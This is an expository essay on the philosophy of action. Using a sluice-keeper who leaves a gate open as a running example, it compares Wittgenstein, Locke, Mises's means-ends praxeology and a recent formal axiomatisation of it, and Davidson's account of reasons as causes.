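# What counts as an action: means and ends, speech, and choosing not to intervene

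## What separates an action from mere behaviour

Philosophers use the word "action" for something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to the agent. Walking up a flight of steps is an action, for example, but tripping on one of them is not. The study of this difference is called the philosophy of action. Courts draw a similar line when they hold somebody responsible, as do economists when they model a choice. Most everyday cases are easy to classify, but it is harder when a person does nothing visible or only speaks.

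One case brings most of the difficulties together. A keeper looks after a sluice, a gate in a river bank that lets water through to the land below. The river is rising. He can close the gate, leave it open, or telephone the farmer whose field lies below and warn him. If he does nothing, the field may flood. The story can go five ways:

- He turns the wheel and closes the gate.
- He leaves the gate open because he wants the field to flood.
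- He means to close it, and forgets.
- He is asleep.
- He decides to leave it open, not knowing that the gate has jammed and would not have closed anyway.

In the last four cases, the gate stays open and the same water reaches the same field, so film of the gate would look identical. Yet hardly anyone would describe the four men the same way, because one let the field flood on purpose and another slept through it.

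### Wittgenstein's subtraction

In the best-known statement of the problem, Wittgenstein (1953) asks in *Philosophical Investigations* what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. It seems that something must be left over, because an arm can go up without its owner raising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises because somebody tickles him. Similarly, if a stronger man grips the sluice keeper's wrists and forces them round with the wheel, the keeper's arms make all the movements that close the gate, but the keeper has not closed it.

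A common answer is that something mental distinguishes an action from mere behaviour. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume took actions to be the effects of desires, acts of will or "volitions" (single episodes of willing), and a modern version of the view takes them to be the effects of intentions.

Wittgenstein's neighbouring remarks cast doubt on several obvious candidates. Straight after the question, he wonders whether the feelings in his muscles and joints could be the willing. Three remarks later, he describes a person in a laboratory who, under an electric current and with his eyes shut, reports that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm lies still. So the feeling can occur without the movement. Wishing and trying are doubtful too, since a person who raises his arm has not wished that it might go up and does not usually *try* to raise it. He also uses no instrument to raise it, which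 is a problem for the view that acting always consists in using one thing to get another.

Wittgenstein's own proposal is modest. Someone who raises his arm voluntarily does not have to wait for it to rise, as he might wait for a pounding heart to settle, and the movement does not surprise him. If he says that he will take two powders now and be sick in half an hour, he does not base the statement about the powders on observing his own behaviour.

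Readers disagree over whether Wittgenstein wanted an answer to his question. According to *Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description* (2022), he attributes it to an imagined opponent and rejects it because it rests on a category mistake, which is the error of treating something as a kind of thing it is not. The speaker in the British Wittgenstein Society's *Wittgenstein & 'Friends' on Action and the Will* likewise finds it absurd to ask how raising one's arm is related to the arm's rising. Several philosophers have argued more generally that no sum of simpler parts adds up to an action, which would make it a mistake to search for the remainder.

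The subtraction has a more immediate drawback in the sluice keeper's case, because it starts from a movement. A keeper who closes the gate moves his arms, and we can ask what closing it involves beyond that. A keeper who wants the flood may not move at all, so there is no movement to subtract. If an intention is what makes turning the wheel an action, he seems to have an intention too, but he lacks the bodily event that the intention was supposed to turn into an action.

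### Action as opposed to what?

It is hard to say what separates an action from mere behaviour, partly because the meaning of "action" depends on what it is contrasted with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each contrast produces a different version of the question, with its own presuppositions.

If acting just means not being passive, almost everything acts. Fire acts on the log it burns, and the river acts on the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* allows for this very broad sense, in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations. This use of the word is legitimate, but it doesn't help with the keeper's case because it counts the water as acting too.

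Reflexes are harder to classify because the body moves by itself. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI* (1689), Locke mentions a man whose arm strikes a friend in a convulsion, and the beating of the heart, which nobody can stop by a thought. Suppose the keeper has such a convulsion and his arm turns the wheel, so that the gate closes and the field stays dry. Most people would deny that he closed the gate. Locke himself uses the word "action" loosely. He declines to call the motion of a struck billiard ball an action of the ball. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* argues that elsewhere in the chapter he counts any motion of a body or operation of a mind as an action, including convulsions.

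It is harder to say whether animals act. A cat stalking a bird is doing something in a way that a fire is not, and Wittgenstein gave that example when he asked what the natural expression of an intention looks like. Aristotle held that animals move voluntarily but that only mature humans, who can deliberate, act in the full sense. Some modern philosophers have denied that animals act at all, because they think acting takes beliefs or reasons of a sort that animals lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes that scepticism as moribund. It also sets out a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues, who find a minimal kind of agency even in bacteria, because bacteria keep themselves in existence by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings. A beaver that blocks the sluice keeps the field as dry as the keeper would, but whether it has acted depends on how much thought one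 takes action to require.

Not every tradition ranks deliberate, purposeful action highest. On one reading of the *Daode Jing*, a classic Daoist text, the ideal way of acting is *wuwei*, or "nonaction", which is neither involuntary nor directed at a goal.

Everyday speech also contrasts acting with talking, as when a neighbour grumbles that the keeper "only talked" when he rang the farmer. Ringing the farmer is still something the keeper does, just as turning a wheel is, and it may get the sheep off the field in time. Wittgenstein remarked that "Words are also deeds", thinking of words that are hard to say, such as a confession of weakness. Locke treated silence and speech alike, holding that someone who can produce either, as he prefers, is free to speak or to stay silent. The telephone call is therefore an action rather than a mere happening, though it can look like a substitute for action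 when compared with practical intervention.

### The terms, and where each keeper falls

*Behaviour* is the widest term. It covers anything a body or system does, including reflexes and the sleeping keeper's breathing, whether or not it serves one of the agent's purposes.

An *intentional action* is something an agent does on purpose, under the description by which the agent understands it. Suppose the keeper intentionally closes the gate and, without intending to, strands a barge he has never noticed. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, stranding the barge is still an action of his, because the same event is intentional when described as closing the gate. (On another version of the view, closing the gate and stranding the barge are two actions, and the intentional one generates the other.) *Action*, without the adjective, therefore covers at least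 intentional actions and unintended ones like this. Accounts of action disagree about how much more it covers.

An *end* is what an agent aims to bring about, and a *means* is what the agent does or uses to bring it about. The same thing can be both an end and a means. If a keeper turns a wheel to close a gate, and closes the gate to keep a field dry, the closed gate is his end in turning the wheel and also a means to the dry field.

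An *omission* is a failure, on purpose or not, to do something that one could have done or that others expected one to do. This definition is so wide that someone who could be writing poetry but isn't counts as omitting to write it. Philosophers often narrow the word to failures to do what the agent was somehow "supposed to do", which excludes the poetry case. But the narrower usage also excludes a person who, in a fit of anger, holds back from striking an opponent whom nobody expected her to strike, even though this is the kind of not-doing that looks most like an exercise of agency.

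She is *refraining*, which means choosing not to do something while knowing that one could do it. *Abstention* is refraining when somebody has put a particular choice, request or vote to the agent. None of the five keepers in the story abstains. The keeper who wants the flood would also be abstaining if the farmer had first rung and asked him to close the gate.

| The keeper | Common ground | In dispute |
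|---|---|---|
| closes the gate | Intentional action; closing the gate is a means, the dry field an end | Nothing that affects the classification |
| leaves it open, wanting the flood | Omission, on purpose; refraining | Whether refraining is itself an action, and whether leaving the gate open is a means |
| forgets | Omission, not on purpose; no refraining | Whether he is to blame, which is a separate question |
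| is asleep | Omission, if he was on duty; no refraining | Only the case in which he went to sleep in order to let the flood come |
| decides to leave it open, the gate having jammed | He made a decision; the gate stayed open | Whether he left it open voluntarily, and what, if anything, he refrained from doing |

Forgetting and sleeping are generally excluded because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, philosophers generally look for agency in not doing something only when the agent intends not to do it. A lecturer who oversleeps because her alarm failed has omitted to teach, but not on purpose. However, the philosopher Randolph Clarke holds that a person can intentionally omit something even while asleep. A keeper who took a sleeping pill so that the river would flood would belong in the same category as the keeper who wants the flood.

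The keeper's case is the first that is seriously disputed. He has an end, knows what will bring it about, and lets it come about. Many philosophers grant that he exercises his agency but deny that he performs an action, because there is no event to identify as the action. To save words, Locke let "action" cover forbearances too, such as sitting still or staying silent when somebody has proposed walking or speaking, and he wrote that they "pass for" actions. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he did this because most of what he had to say about actions also applied to forbearances, and he did not think forbearances were literally actions.

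Treating the keeper's decision as the action raises a similar problem, because it is unclear whether deciding is itself something people do intentionally. Nobody first intends to decide to leave the gate open and then decides to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele answers that a person intends to settle the practical question, so making a decision is intentional even if arriving at that particular decision is not. Even if Mele is right, deciding to leave a gate open is different from leaving it open, and it remains doubtful whether leaving it open is an action.

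The jammed gate resembles a famous earlier example from Locke. He imagined a man whom others carry, fast asleep, into a room with a person he longs to see, and lock in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke thought it obvious that the man stays voluntarily and that he is not free to leave. By the same reasoning, the keeper leaves the gate open voluntarily, though he could not have closed it. Critics object that a voluntary forbearance, for Locke, has to result from the person's willing it, and the locked door would have kept the man in the room whatever he willed. A possible reply is that the lock and the man's will are both causes of his staying, and each is enough on its own. The jam and the keeper's decision would then each be enough to keep the gate open.

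Locke's verdict concerns what is voluntary, and refraining requires more. The keeper believed he could close the gate, but he could not know this because it was false. So by the definition above, he did not refrain from closing it. He could still have tried the wheel or warned the farmer by telephone. If he considered either and decided against it, he refrained from doing it, regardless of the jam.

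Three accounts of action give different grounds for judging these cases. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that to act is to use means to reach an end. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is behaviour explained by the agent's own reasons. In logics of choice, which are formal systems that model the options open to an agent at a given moment, to act is to choose among those options.

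## Action as the use of means to reach an end

Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which explains prices and markets starting from individuals' choices. He wanted to derive economics by logic from the fact that people act, and he called the general theory of action *praxeology*. He set out its basic concept in the first chapter of *Human Action* (1949), which Mises Daily excerpted as *Acting Man*.

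Mises defines human action as purposeful behaviour, and more specifically as "the employment of means for the attainment of ends". The sluice keeper who closes the gate fits this definition. Mises also counts doing nothing as action, provided the person could have done something else.

The German sociologist Max Weber had counted omissions as actions before Mises did. His *Economy and Society*, which appeared in 1922, defined action as human behaviour to which the agent attaches a subjective meaning, and it expressly included omitting to do something and putting up with something. Mises defined action by the agent's ends instead. The difference matters little for the keeper who leaves the gate open because he wants a flood, but it matters for the keeper who forgets to close it. The forgetful keeper attaches no meaning to the open gate, so he has not acted in Weber's sense, but it is less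 clear whether he has acted in Mises's.

### Three conditions for acting

According to Mises, a person acts only if three conditions hold:

- The person feels some uneasiness about how things are.
- The person imagines a more satisfactory state of affairs.
- The person expects that purposeful behaviour can remove the uneasiness, or at least reduce it.

The third condition separates acting from wishing. Mises gives the example of a man who wishes the sun would drive off the clouds. He is dissatisfied and can picture something better, but he doesn't think he can do anything about the weather. A farmer who lies awake hoping the river will fall is in the same position.

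A person can act even when the expectation is wrong. Mises mentions doctors who, a hundred years before he wrote, treated cancer with methods that later doctors rejected. They still acted, because they chose a treatment to cure the patient. Likewise, a keeper who strains at a jammed wheel is acting even though the gate will not move.

A reflex meets none of the conditions. If a man swallows poison, his organs start to counteract it whatever he thinks or wants. If he also takes an antidote, that is an action. Mises admits that it can be hard to tell whether particular behaviour is voluntary, but insists that the distinction itself is sharp.

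However, Mises draws the line in an unusual place. In his view, a murderer driven by an urge he doesn't understand still acts, and so does someone who could suppress a reflex but lets it happen. Mises had explained in his 1933 book *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, excerpted in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader*, that conduct with an unconscious origin is action to the extent that conscious behaviour could have prevented it.

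### Why doing nothing counts

Mises also counts idleness as action. If a person could change the course of events and doesn't, what happens next depends on him just as much as if he had interfered. Mises concludes that a lethargic man acts no less than a vigorous one.

It is sensible for an economist to count abstaining as an action, because every choice means giving something up. Someone who saves money abstains from things he could have bought, and a merchant who turns down an offer keeps his stock. Neither has to move, yet both affect prices. An economist who counted only purchases and sales as actions could not explain why the merchant still has his goods.

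The position also accounts for the keeper who wants the flood. He knows the *default course* (what will happen if he does not intervene), which is that the water will come through the open gate. He also knows that turning the wheel would stop it. The other keeper uses the same causal knowledge when he closes the gate. Mises held that a thing becomes a means when somebody plans to use it for some end, and a plan can include an open gate as well as a closed one. It would therefore be odd to say that the gate serves only the purpose of the keeper who touched the wheel.

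This argument works for people who have a plan, but Mises's wording also covers people without one. In the 1933 text he wrote that "even negligence and passivity are action" if the person could have chosen another course. A keeper who forgets to close the gate is negligent and could have closed it, so by this rule he acts. But he does not meet the three conditions, because about the gate he feels no uneasiness, imagines nothing better and expects nothing.

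So Mises offers two tests, one about what the agent has in mind and one about what the agent could have done. The forgetful keeper passes only the second, while the keeper whose gate has jammed passes only the first, because he has an end and expects to reach it by leaving the gate alone but could not have closed it.

### The theory as a set of axioms

Writing down every premise makes it easier to see what follows from Mises's view. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) does this in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some of the objects in a domain. Its language has five *sorts*, or kinds of object (actors, actions, ends, things and times), and six basic relations.

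| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts(*a*, *α*, *t*) | Actor *a* performs action *α* at time *t* | The keeper closes the gate at six o'clock |
| Avail(*a*, *α*, *t*) | Action *α* is available to *a* at *t* | He could telephone the farmer at six |
| EndOf(*α*, *E*) | Action *α* aims at end *E* | Closing the gate aims at a dry field |
| Use(*α*, *x*) | Action *α* employs thing *x* | Closing the gate employs the wheel |
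| *E* ≻ *F*, for *a* at *t* | Actor *a* ranks *E* above *F* at *t* | At six he ranks a dry field above a flooded one |
| *t* < *s* | Time *t* comes before time *s* | Six o'clock comes before seven |

The actions available to an actor at a given time make up the actor's *choice menu*. Six of the axioms matter most here:

- P1: at every time, each actor has at least one action available.
- P2: actors perform only available actions.
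- P3: every action has an end.
- P4: no action has more than one end.
- C1: an actor performs at most one action at a time.
- O1, "always-acting": at every time, each actor performs some action.

In symbols, O1 is ∀*a* ∀*t* ∃*α* Acts(*a*, *α*, *t*).

Take the keeper at six o'clock. By O1 he performs at least one action, and by C1 he performs at most one, so he performs exactly one. By P2 it was on his menu. By P3 it has at least one end, and by P4 at most one. He therefore performs exactly one action with exactly one end, and the same reasoning applies to every actor at every time. (P1 is redundant here. If people always perform something, and perform only what is available, then something is always available.)

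Komendarczyk and colleagues interpret "exactly one" broadly. A single action can have several parts, so a man who walks while chewing gum performs one action, and a single end can be a bundle of goals. They also distinguish actions by their meaning, so walking for exercise and walking to work are different actions even if the steps are the same. By this standard, leaving the gate open to flood the field and leaving it open to finish lunch are different actions.

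Suppose that the keeper's menu at six contains three actions. He can close the gate to keep the field dry, leave it open to flood the field, or telephone the farmer to save the sheep. He wants the flood, so he leaves the gate open. The economist Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, called a preference shown in this way a *demonstrated preference*. In the formal version, an actor demonstrates a preference for *E* over *F* at a given time if he performs an action with end *E* while another action, with a different end *F*, is available. So the keeper has demonstrated that he prefers flooding the field both to keeping it dry and to saving the sheep.

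His choice does not show how he ranks the dry field against the safe sheep, because he chose neither. The axiom O2 still requires him to rank them, as it does for any two ends on a menu. Komendarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation, which no finite record of choices could confirm.

The relation EndOf concerns the end an actor aims at, whether or not he reaches it. A modeller can therefore put "turn the wheel" on the menu with the dry field as its end even if the gate is jammed, since the keeper could still have turned the wheel, or at least pushed it. If he leaves it alone, he demonstrates the same preference as a keeper who does so with a working gate.

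None of these six axioms mentions Use. Every action needs an end, but no axiom requires it to employ any thing, and in the worked example about Robinson Crusoe, foraging uses nothing. The theory can therefore easily include the keeper who doesn't touch the gate and Wittgenstein's man, who raises his arm without using anything to raise it. But this also means that the half of Mises's definition about means has no force in the formal theory. A defender could reply that a person's body and time are always means, even if the modeller leaves them off the list of things. Komendarczyk and colleagues count time as a scarce means, because doing one thing at a given moment rules out doing another. On that reply every action uses means, but so does everything else a person could spend time on, so mentioning means no longer helps to pick out actions.

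Komendarczyk and colleagues also built a model in which Crusoe satisfies all the axioms over an endless series of times, and checked it with Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. The model establishes that the axioms do not contradict one another, but not that real people satisfy them. O1 is the most doubtful axiom in that respect.

### Contentment and sleep

In the chapter that Mises Daily excerpts, Mises writes that a perfectly content man "would not act; he would simply live free from care." According to O1, however, every actor acts all the time.

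Komendarczyk and colleagues repeat Mises's point that an actor stays at rest if any of the three conditions is missing. They leave the conditions out of their formal language because, they say, including them would not affect any theorem in the paper. But if we add the rule that nobody acts without feeling uneasy, O1 implies that every actor feels uneasy at every moment. This result is consistent, but it is a strong claim about human life to derive from a definition.

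One reply is that the content man was meant as an imaginary limit, useful for contrast, and not as a real person who acts. In 1933 Mises wrote that perfect satisfaction belongs to the idea of a perfect being, which the human mind cannot conceive.

This deals with permanent bliss but not with ordinary contentment. A keeper who sits on the bank for ten minutes on a fine evening and wants nothing to be different is acting, according to Mises, because he could get up. Yet he has no obvious uneasiness. Mises could say that the keeper stays where he is because he would be less satisfied if he got up. But then "uneasiness" would no longer be something the keeper feels. It would mean only that he ranks sitting above his other options, so it would no longer be a separate condition for action that a person might fail to meet.

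Sleep is a bigger problem, because O1 requires the keeper to be performing some action even if he is asleep at three in the morning. That action can't be sleeping, because Komendarczyk and colleagues intend to include only conscious, purposeful actions.

Going to bed is chosen for an end, which is rest. In one example, Crusoe divides the 24 hours of his day between labour and leisure, with rest as his most urgent leisure end. But a sleeper is not choosing anything while he sleeps, because he cannot consider getting up, even if we might treat his sleep as the continuation of his earlier choice. This distinguishes him from the spectator in Rothbard's argument that continuing to watch a game is as much an action as leaving to go for a drive. The spectator's staying counts as action because he could decide to leave at any moment.

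We could instead leave the hours of sleep out of the model, but only if nobody in it acts during them. Komendarczyk and colleagues describe times as moments at which actions occur, so the hours when Crusoe sleeps alone on his island need not be times. The keeper and the farmer are in the same model, though, and all the actors in a model share the same times. If the farmer gets up at three to check on his sheep, three o'clock is one of the times, and by O1 the keeper is acting too.

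The best repair is to weaken O1 so that it says an actor performs some action whenever the actor is consciously choosing. The earlier derivation then holds only for those moments, so the axiom no longer supports the claim that people always act. Economists would lose very little, since people rarely trade without consciously choosing to. But the weaker axiom needs a term for conscious choice, and as Komendarczyk and colleagues point out, their language has no way to distinguish conscious from unconscious behaviour, so whoever builds the model has to decide when a person is choosing.

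### What the forgetful keeper prefers

Even the weaker axiom gives a strange result for the keeper who forgets. At six o'clock he is awake in his hut and has forgotten the gate. He has chosen to read the newspaper, and his end is to learn the news. It was physically possible for him to close the gate to keep the field dry. By the definition of demonstrated preference, he has therefore shown that he prefers the news to a dry field.

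Komendarczyk and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the end of the action someone performs ranks above every other end on the menu. So at six o'clock the keeper wanted the news more than anything else he could have pursued. Yet he may care far more about the field than about the newspaper, and he would have run to the wheel if he had remembered it.

Mises could accept the result, since he said that negligence is action. But a callous keeper who remembers the gate and would rather finish the sports page demonstrates the same preference as the forgetful keeper. When we call the forgetful keeper negligent, we mean that he failed to think of the field, not that he thought of it and put it second.

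A better reply is to count fewer alternatives as options. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* explains that the "options" in talk of demonstrated preference are the alternatives an actor has in mind. Closing the gate was therefore not an option for the forgetful keeper, who demonstrated no preference about the field, while the callous keeper did demonstrate one because he had the gate in mind.

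This seems right, but it raises two problems. Komendarczyk and colleagues assume that an observer can work out the menu from what is physically possible, whereas on this reply the observer has to know what the keeper was thinking about. The reply also implies that the forgetful keeper acts in reading the newspaper but not in leaving the gate open, which contradicts Mises's statement about negligence. If we confine the theory to conscious choice, we have to confine both the times and the menus, and give up Mises's broad claim that people act whenever they could have interfered.

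Mistaken beliefs raise a related difficulty. Suppose a keeper leaves the gate open because he wrongly believes this will drain the field. He acts just like the keeper who wants a flood, though he wants the opposite. We can't infer people's preferences from their choices unless we know what they believe. Philosophers call this objection the argument from belief, and they usually direct it at revealed preference theory, the more mainstream view that identifies preferences with patterns of choice. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) considers an attempt to dispel the argument and gives reasons for resisting it.

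Komendarczyk and colleagues say their view differs from revealed preference theory because it doesn't assume that preferences stay the same over time. That difference doesn't help with the mistaken keeper, whose problem arises at a single moment. They can still describe him correctly, because they distinguish actions by meaning. His action is leaving the gate open to drain the field, and its end is a dry field, so their theory attributes the right preference to him. But his choice doesn't reveal his aim, because nobody could tell that he performed this action without first knowing what he was trying to do.

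Demonstrated preference still has a more modest use. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, distinguishes five ways to interpret the concept. He rejects the usual Austrian claim that demonstrated preferences are the only ones that matter in economics, and accepts only the claim that they are the only ones that matter *in the economy*. This is plausible if it means that wants that nobody acts on do not move prices. Similarly, the forgetful keeper's concern for the field does not keep the water out, but he still has that concern, and an account of what he did on purpose has to allow for it.

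### Can anyone deny that people act?

Defenders of Mises often claim that it is impossible to argue against his starting point. Futerman and Block (2017), in *A Praxeological Approach to Intentional Action*, state the "action axiom" as the claim that an acting person is eager to replace a less satisfactory state of affairs with a more satisfactory one. A critic who tries to refute the axiom chooses means (arguments) to reach an end (refuting it), and presumably expects to be more satisfied afterwards. Futerman and Block conclude that the critic affirms the axiom by denying it.

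This is a good argument against somebody who says that nobody ever acts for an end, because that person's own behaviour is a counterexample, but it is weak against somebody who says only that *some* actions have no end. A critic can agree that she had an end in making her objection and still deny that people have one when they jump for joy. Similarly, the sentence "Not every sentence is in English" is true even though it is in English. At most, the argument establishes that one person acted for an end on one occasion, so it does not establish O1, which concerns everybody at all times.

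Futerman and Block also hold that the axiom applies in every thinkable world. This doesn't follow from their argument either, because a claim can be impossible to assert truthfully without being necessarily false. For example, "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever anyone says it aloud, but there are plenty of times when nobody is speaking.

Futerman and Block call the axiom synthetic a priori, meaning that it is a claim about the world that does not depend on experience. But they also write that there is action if and only if there is purposeful behaviour, which looks like a definition. The philosopher Alexander Linsbichler, who contributed to a 2024 special issue of *Philosophical Problems in Science* on the foundations of economics, has argued that the axiom should be construed as analytic, or true because of what its words mean. If he is right, someone who rejects the axiom is using the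 word "action" more broadly than Mises did, not contradicting herself. The definition alone also can't establish how much of what people do is action in Mises's sense.

The economist Alan Sweezy made an older version of this complaint, objecting that "Each individual acts as he desires" amounts to "each individual acts as he acts". In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard (1956) replied that critics like Sweezy did not understand how economists can reach substantive truths by deduction.

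Sweezy's complaint is fair on one result from the 2026 axioms. Komendarczyk and colleagues prove that people do what they most prefer, but the proof takes only a few lines from an axiom that puts every demonstrated preference into the actor's ranking. They describe the result as a check on that axiom, not as an independent discovery.

Other results are more substantive, such as the law of diminishing marginal utility, by which each extra unit of a good goes to a less urgent want than the units before it. To derive it, Komendarczyk and colleagues introduce five further premises, including one that people never assign a unit to a lesser want while a greater want that the good could serve goes unserved. Mises thought that the idea of action already contained all this. Rothbard was right that deduction can lead to substantive conclusions, but here the premises are substantive too. A critic who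 argues against Mises does not thereby confirm that she allocates goods to her wants in order of urgency.

### Is all action rational?

Mises held that human action is always rational, so the phrase "rational action" is redundant. Futerman and Block explain that this is a claim about the structure of action, in which the agent picks the means that seem best to him at the time, however badly informed he is. Mises included actions done in anger or passion. Strong emotion makes the goal look more attractive and the sacrifice it requires look smaller, but in his view the person still weighs one against the other. As evidence, he claimed that the threat of severe punishment deters even people acting out of passion.

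Understood this way, the claim rules out very little. Komendarczyk and colleagues show that whatever choices an actor makes, there is a ranking at each moment that fits them. The ranking may change from one moment to the next. A keeper who closes the gate at six, opens it at five past and closes it again at ten past, for no discoverable reason, is as rational as any other keeper, since each time he does what he ranks highest at that moment. So knowing that a person acts rationally doesn't help us predict how he will behave.

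The claim does rule out intentional actions that have no end, and the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued in "Arational Actions" (1991) that these are common. People jump for joy, ruffle a child's hair out of affection, or scratch out the eyes in a photograph of someone they hate. They do these things intentionally, but out of emotion rather than to achieve anything. The person scratching the photograph, for example, does not believe she is hurting her enemy.

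Mises could reply that she wants relief from her feelings. This is sometimes true, as when someone punches a pillow to calm down. But by Mises's third condition, a strong feeling is not enough. She must also *expect* that scratching the photograph will make her feel better, and she may have no such thought. The person jumping for joy is a harder case because she seems to have no uneasiness to relieve. If a defender insists that she must have had some because otherwise she would not have jumped, then the jump is the only evidence for the uneasiness that is supposed to explain it.

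The point about punishment doesn't show that what the woman with the photograph did was a means to something. She might well have stopped if its owner had walked in, but that suggests only that she could have held back and that she was sensitive to bad consequences. Confining the theory to conscious choice helped with the sleeper, but it doesn't help here, because she is awake and knows what she is doing.

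A defender could say instead that the end is the activity itself, and she jumps in order to jump. Both the Austrian school and the axioms allow this. Rothbard classed activities done purely for their own sake as play, which he distinguished from labour, and P3 requires only that there be some end. But someone who jumps in order to jump is not using one thing to get another. To include her, the defender has to read "the employment of means for the attainment of ends" so broadly that it covers doing anything one wants to do.

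Weber made more allowance for such cases by counting action from emotion and action from ingrained habit as separate types of social action, rather than trying to explain them as the pursuit of ends. He placed both near the border of meaningful behaviour.

The Daoist ideal of *wuwei*, or nonaction, raises a similar problem without the strong emotion. Readers often illustrate it with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text, about a cook who carves oxen by letting his knife follow the gaps in the joints. The cook works without strain and doesn't plan each cut, but he is trying to carve an ox, and Mises never required strain or careful deliberation. If *wuwei* means this kind of effortless skill, it is action in Mises's sense.

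On the reading of the *Daode Jing* mentioned earlier, *wuwei* is voluntary but has no goal, which makes it harder to fit into a means-and-ends account. The closest discussion in Mises's chapter is a short passage on philosophies that advise people to give up action altogether. He attributes this advice to Buddhism and Schopenhauer, describes their ideal as becoming inert like a plant, and says that praxeology deals only with people who act. "Inert" would not describe a Daoist sage, who is awake and responsive and may have a state to govern.

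Mises would more likely say that a ruler who leaves his subjects alone is acting, because he could have interfered and chose not to as a means to good order. Some lines of the *Daode Jing* support this view, such as the promise that through nonaction nothing remains undone. But a person can reliably bring about a result without aiming at it. On the goalless reading, leaving people alone leads to order, but the ruler does not do it for that reason. A keeper with the same attitude would know that he could close the gate, and would leave it open without wanting the field either wet or dry. To count this as action, Mises would have to drop the requirement of an end or attribute to the keeper an end he does not have.

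## Action as behaviour explained by the agent's reasons

We can explain why the keeper turned the wheel by giving his reason, which was to keep the field dry. The tickling explains why the sleeper's arm went up, but the sleeper had no reason of his own. Many philosophers use this difference to distinguish action from mere behaviour, holding that an action is something we can explain by the agent's reasons for doing it. They disagree about how a reason explains what somebody does, and so they count different things as actions.

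### A desire and a belief

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) gives the most influential account of this kind, in papers dating from the 1960s onwards. He holds that somebody who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, social conventions and passing urges. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the agent's *primary reason*. They *rationalise* the action by showing what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view. The keeper, for example, wants to keep the field dry and believes that turning the wheel will do so.

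An agent's reason for acting doesn't have to be a good one. Davidson imagines a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint but has never thought it worth doing. If he gives in one day, the yen still explains why he drinks it.

So far this is close to Mises, because the pro attitude sets an end and the belief usually picks out a means. But Davidson requires only a belief that the action is of the wanted kind, so he has less trouble with the person who jumps for joy. She may say she jumped "for no reason", which Davidson takes to mean that she had no reason beyond wanting to. She wanted to jump and knew that she was jumping, so she had a primary reason even if jumping wasn't a means to anything else. Davidson admits that such a reason gives very little information. We learn from it that she jumped intentionally, but it leaves out the joy, which Hursthouse thought explained such actions.

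Davidson's account also deals easily with the keeper who forgets to close the gate. Nothing in his mind rationalises leaving it open, so he did not leave it open for a reason, although he did have a reason for reading the newspaper.

### One action under several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that he has done one thing, which we can describe in these four ways. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, since he didn't know he was doing so. A reason therefore explains an action only under certain descriptions. More exactly, a primary reason for an action *A* under a description *d* consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property, and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property.

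Davidson later used the same idea to say which events are actions. A person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. He tests this on three ways of spilling coffee:

- I spill the coffee on purpose.
- I empty the cup on purpose, wrongly thinking that it holds tea.
- You jog my hand, and the coffee spills.

In the second case I don't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still my action because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which I do intentionally. In the third case I do nothing intentionally, so the spilling is not my action. Similarly, a naval officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz* has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the firing button, the ship still sinks, but he is not the agent.

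By this criterion, the keeper who unknowingly strands a barge has acted, but the keeper whose arm turns the wheel in a convulsion has not.

### Why the reason must also be a cause

When Davidson published the first of these papers in 1963, many philosophers thought that a reason could not be a cause. A. I. Melden, influenced by Wittgenstein, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden held that we explain the driver's action by describing it more fully, as signalling, which makes it intelligible without mentioning its causes.

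Davidson agreed that reasons make actions intelligible, but he argued that this account was incomplete, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip intelligible, but suppose Larry went because he wanted the haircut and not because he wanted the soda. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and the desire for cream soda did not.

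Mises's definition has the same gap. Turning the wheel might both keep the field dry and impress an inspector, and a keeper might want both results but act for only one. In the axioms of Komendarczyk and colleagues, the relation EndOf records which end an action has, but the axioms don't explain what makes the record correct. Davidson offers an explanation by adding a requirement to the means-ends definition. The agent's end and his belief about how to reach it must cause what he does.

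Melden's reply was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. Wanting to signal does not seem independent of signalling, since the driver would not count as signalling intentionally without that wish. But this confuses events with our descriptions of them. We call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré raised a different objection. They said that causes involve general laws, whereas "he did it because she threatened him" does not imply that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Davidson replied that we often know that one event caused another without knowing the law that connects them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events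 reported on those pages. Any law that covers the two events would describe them in other terms, and a law that connects reasons with actions might likewise describe them in terms of physics or neurology.

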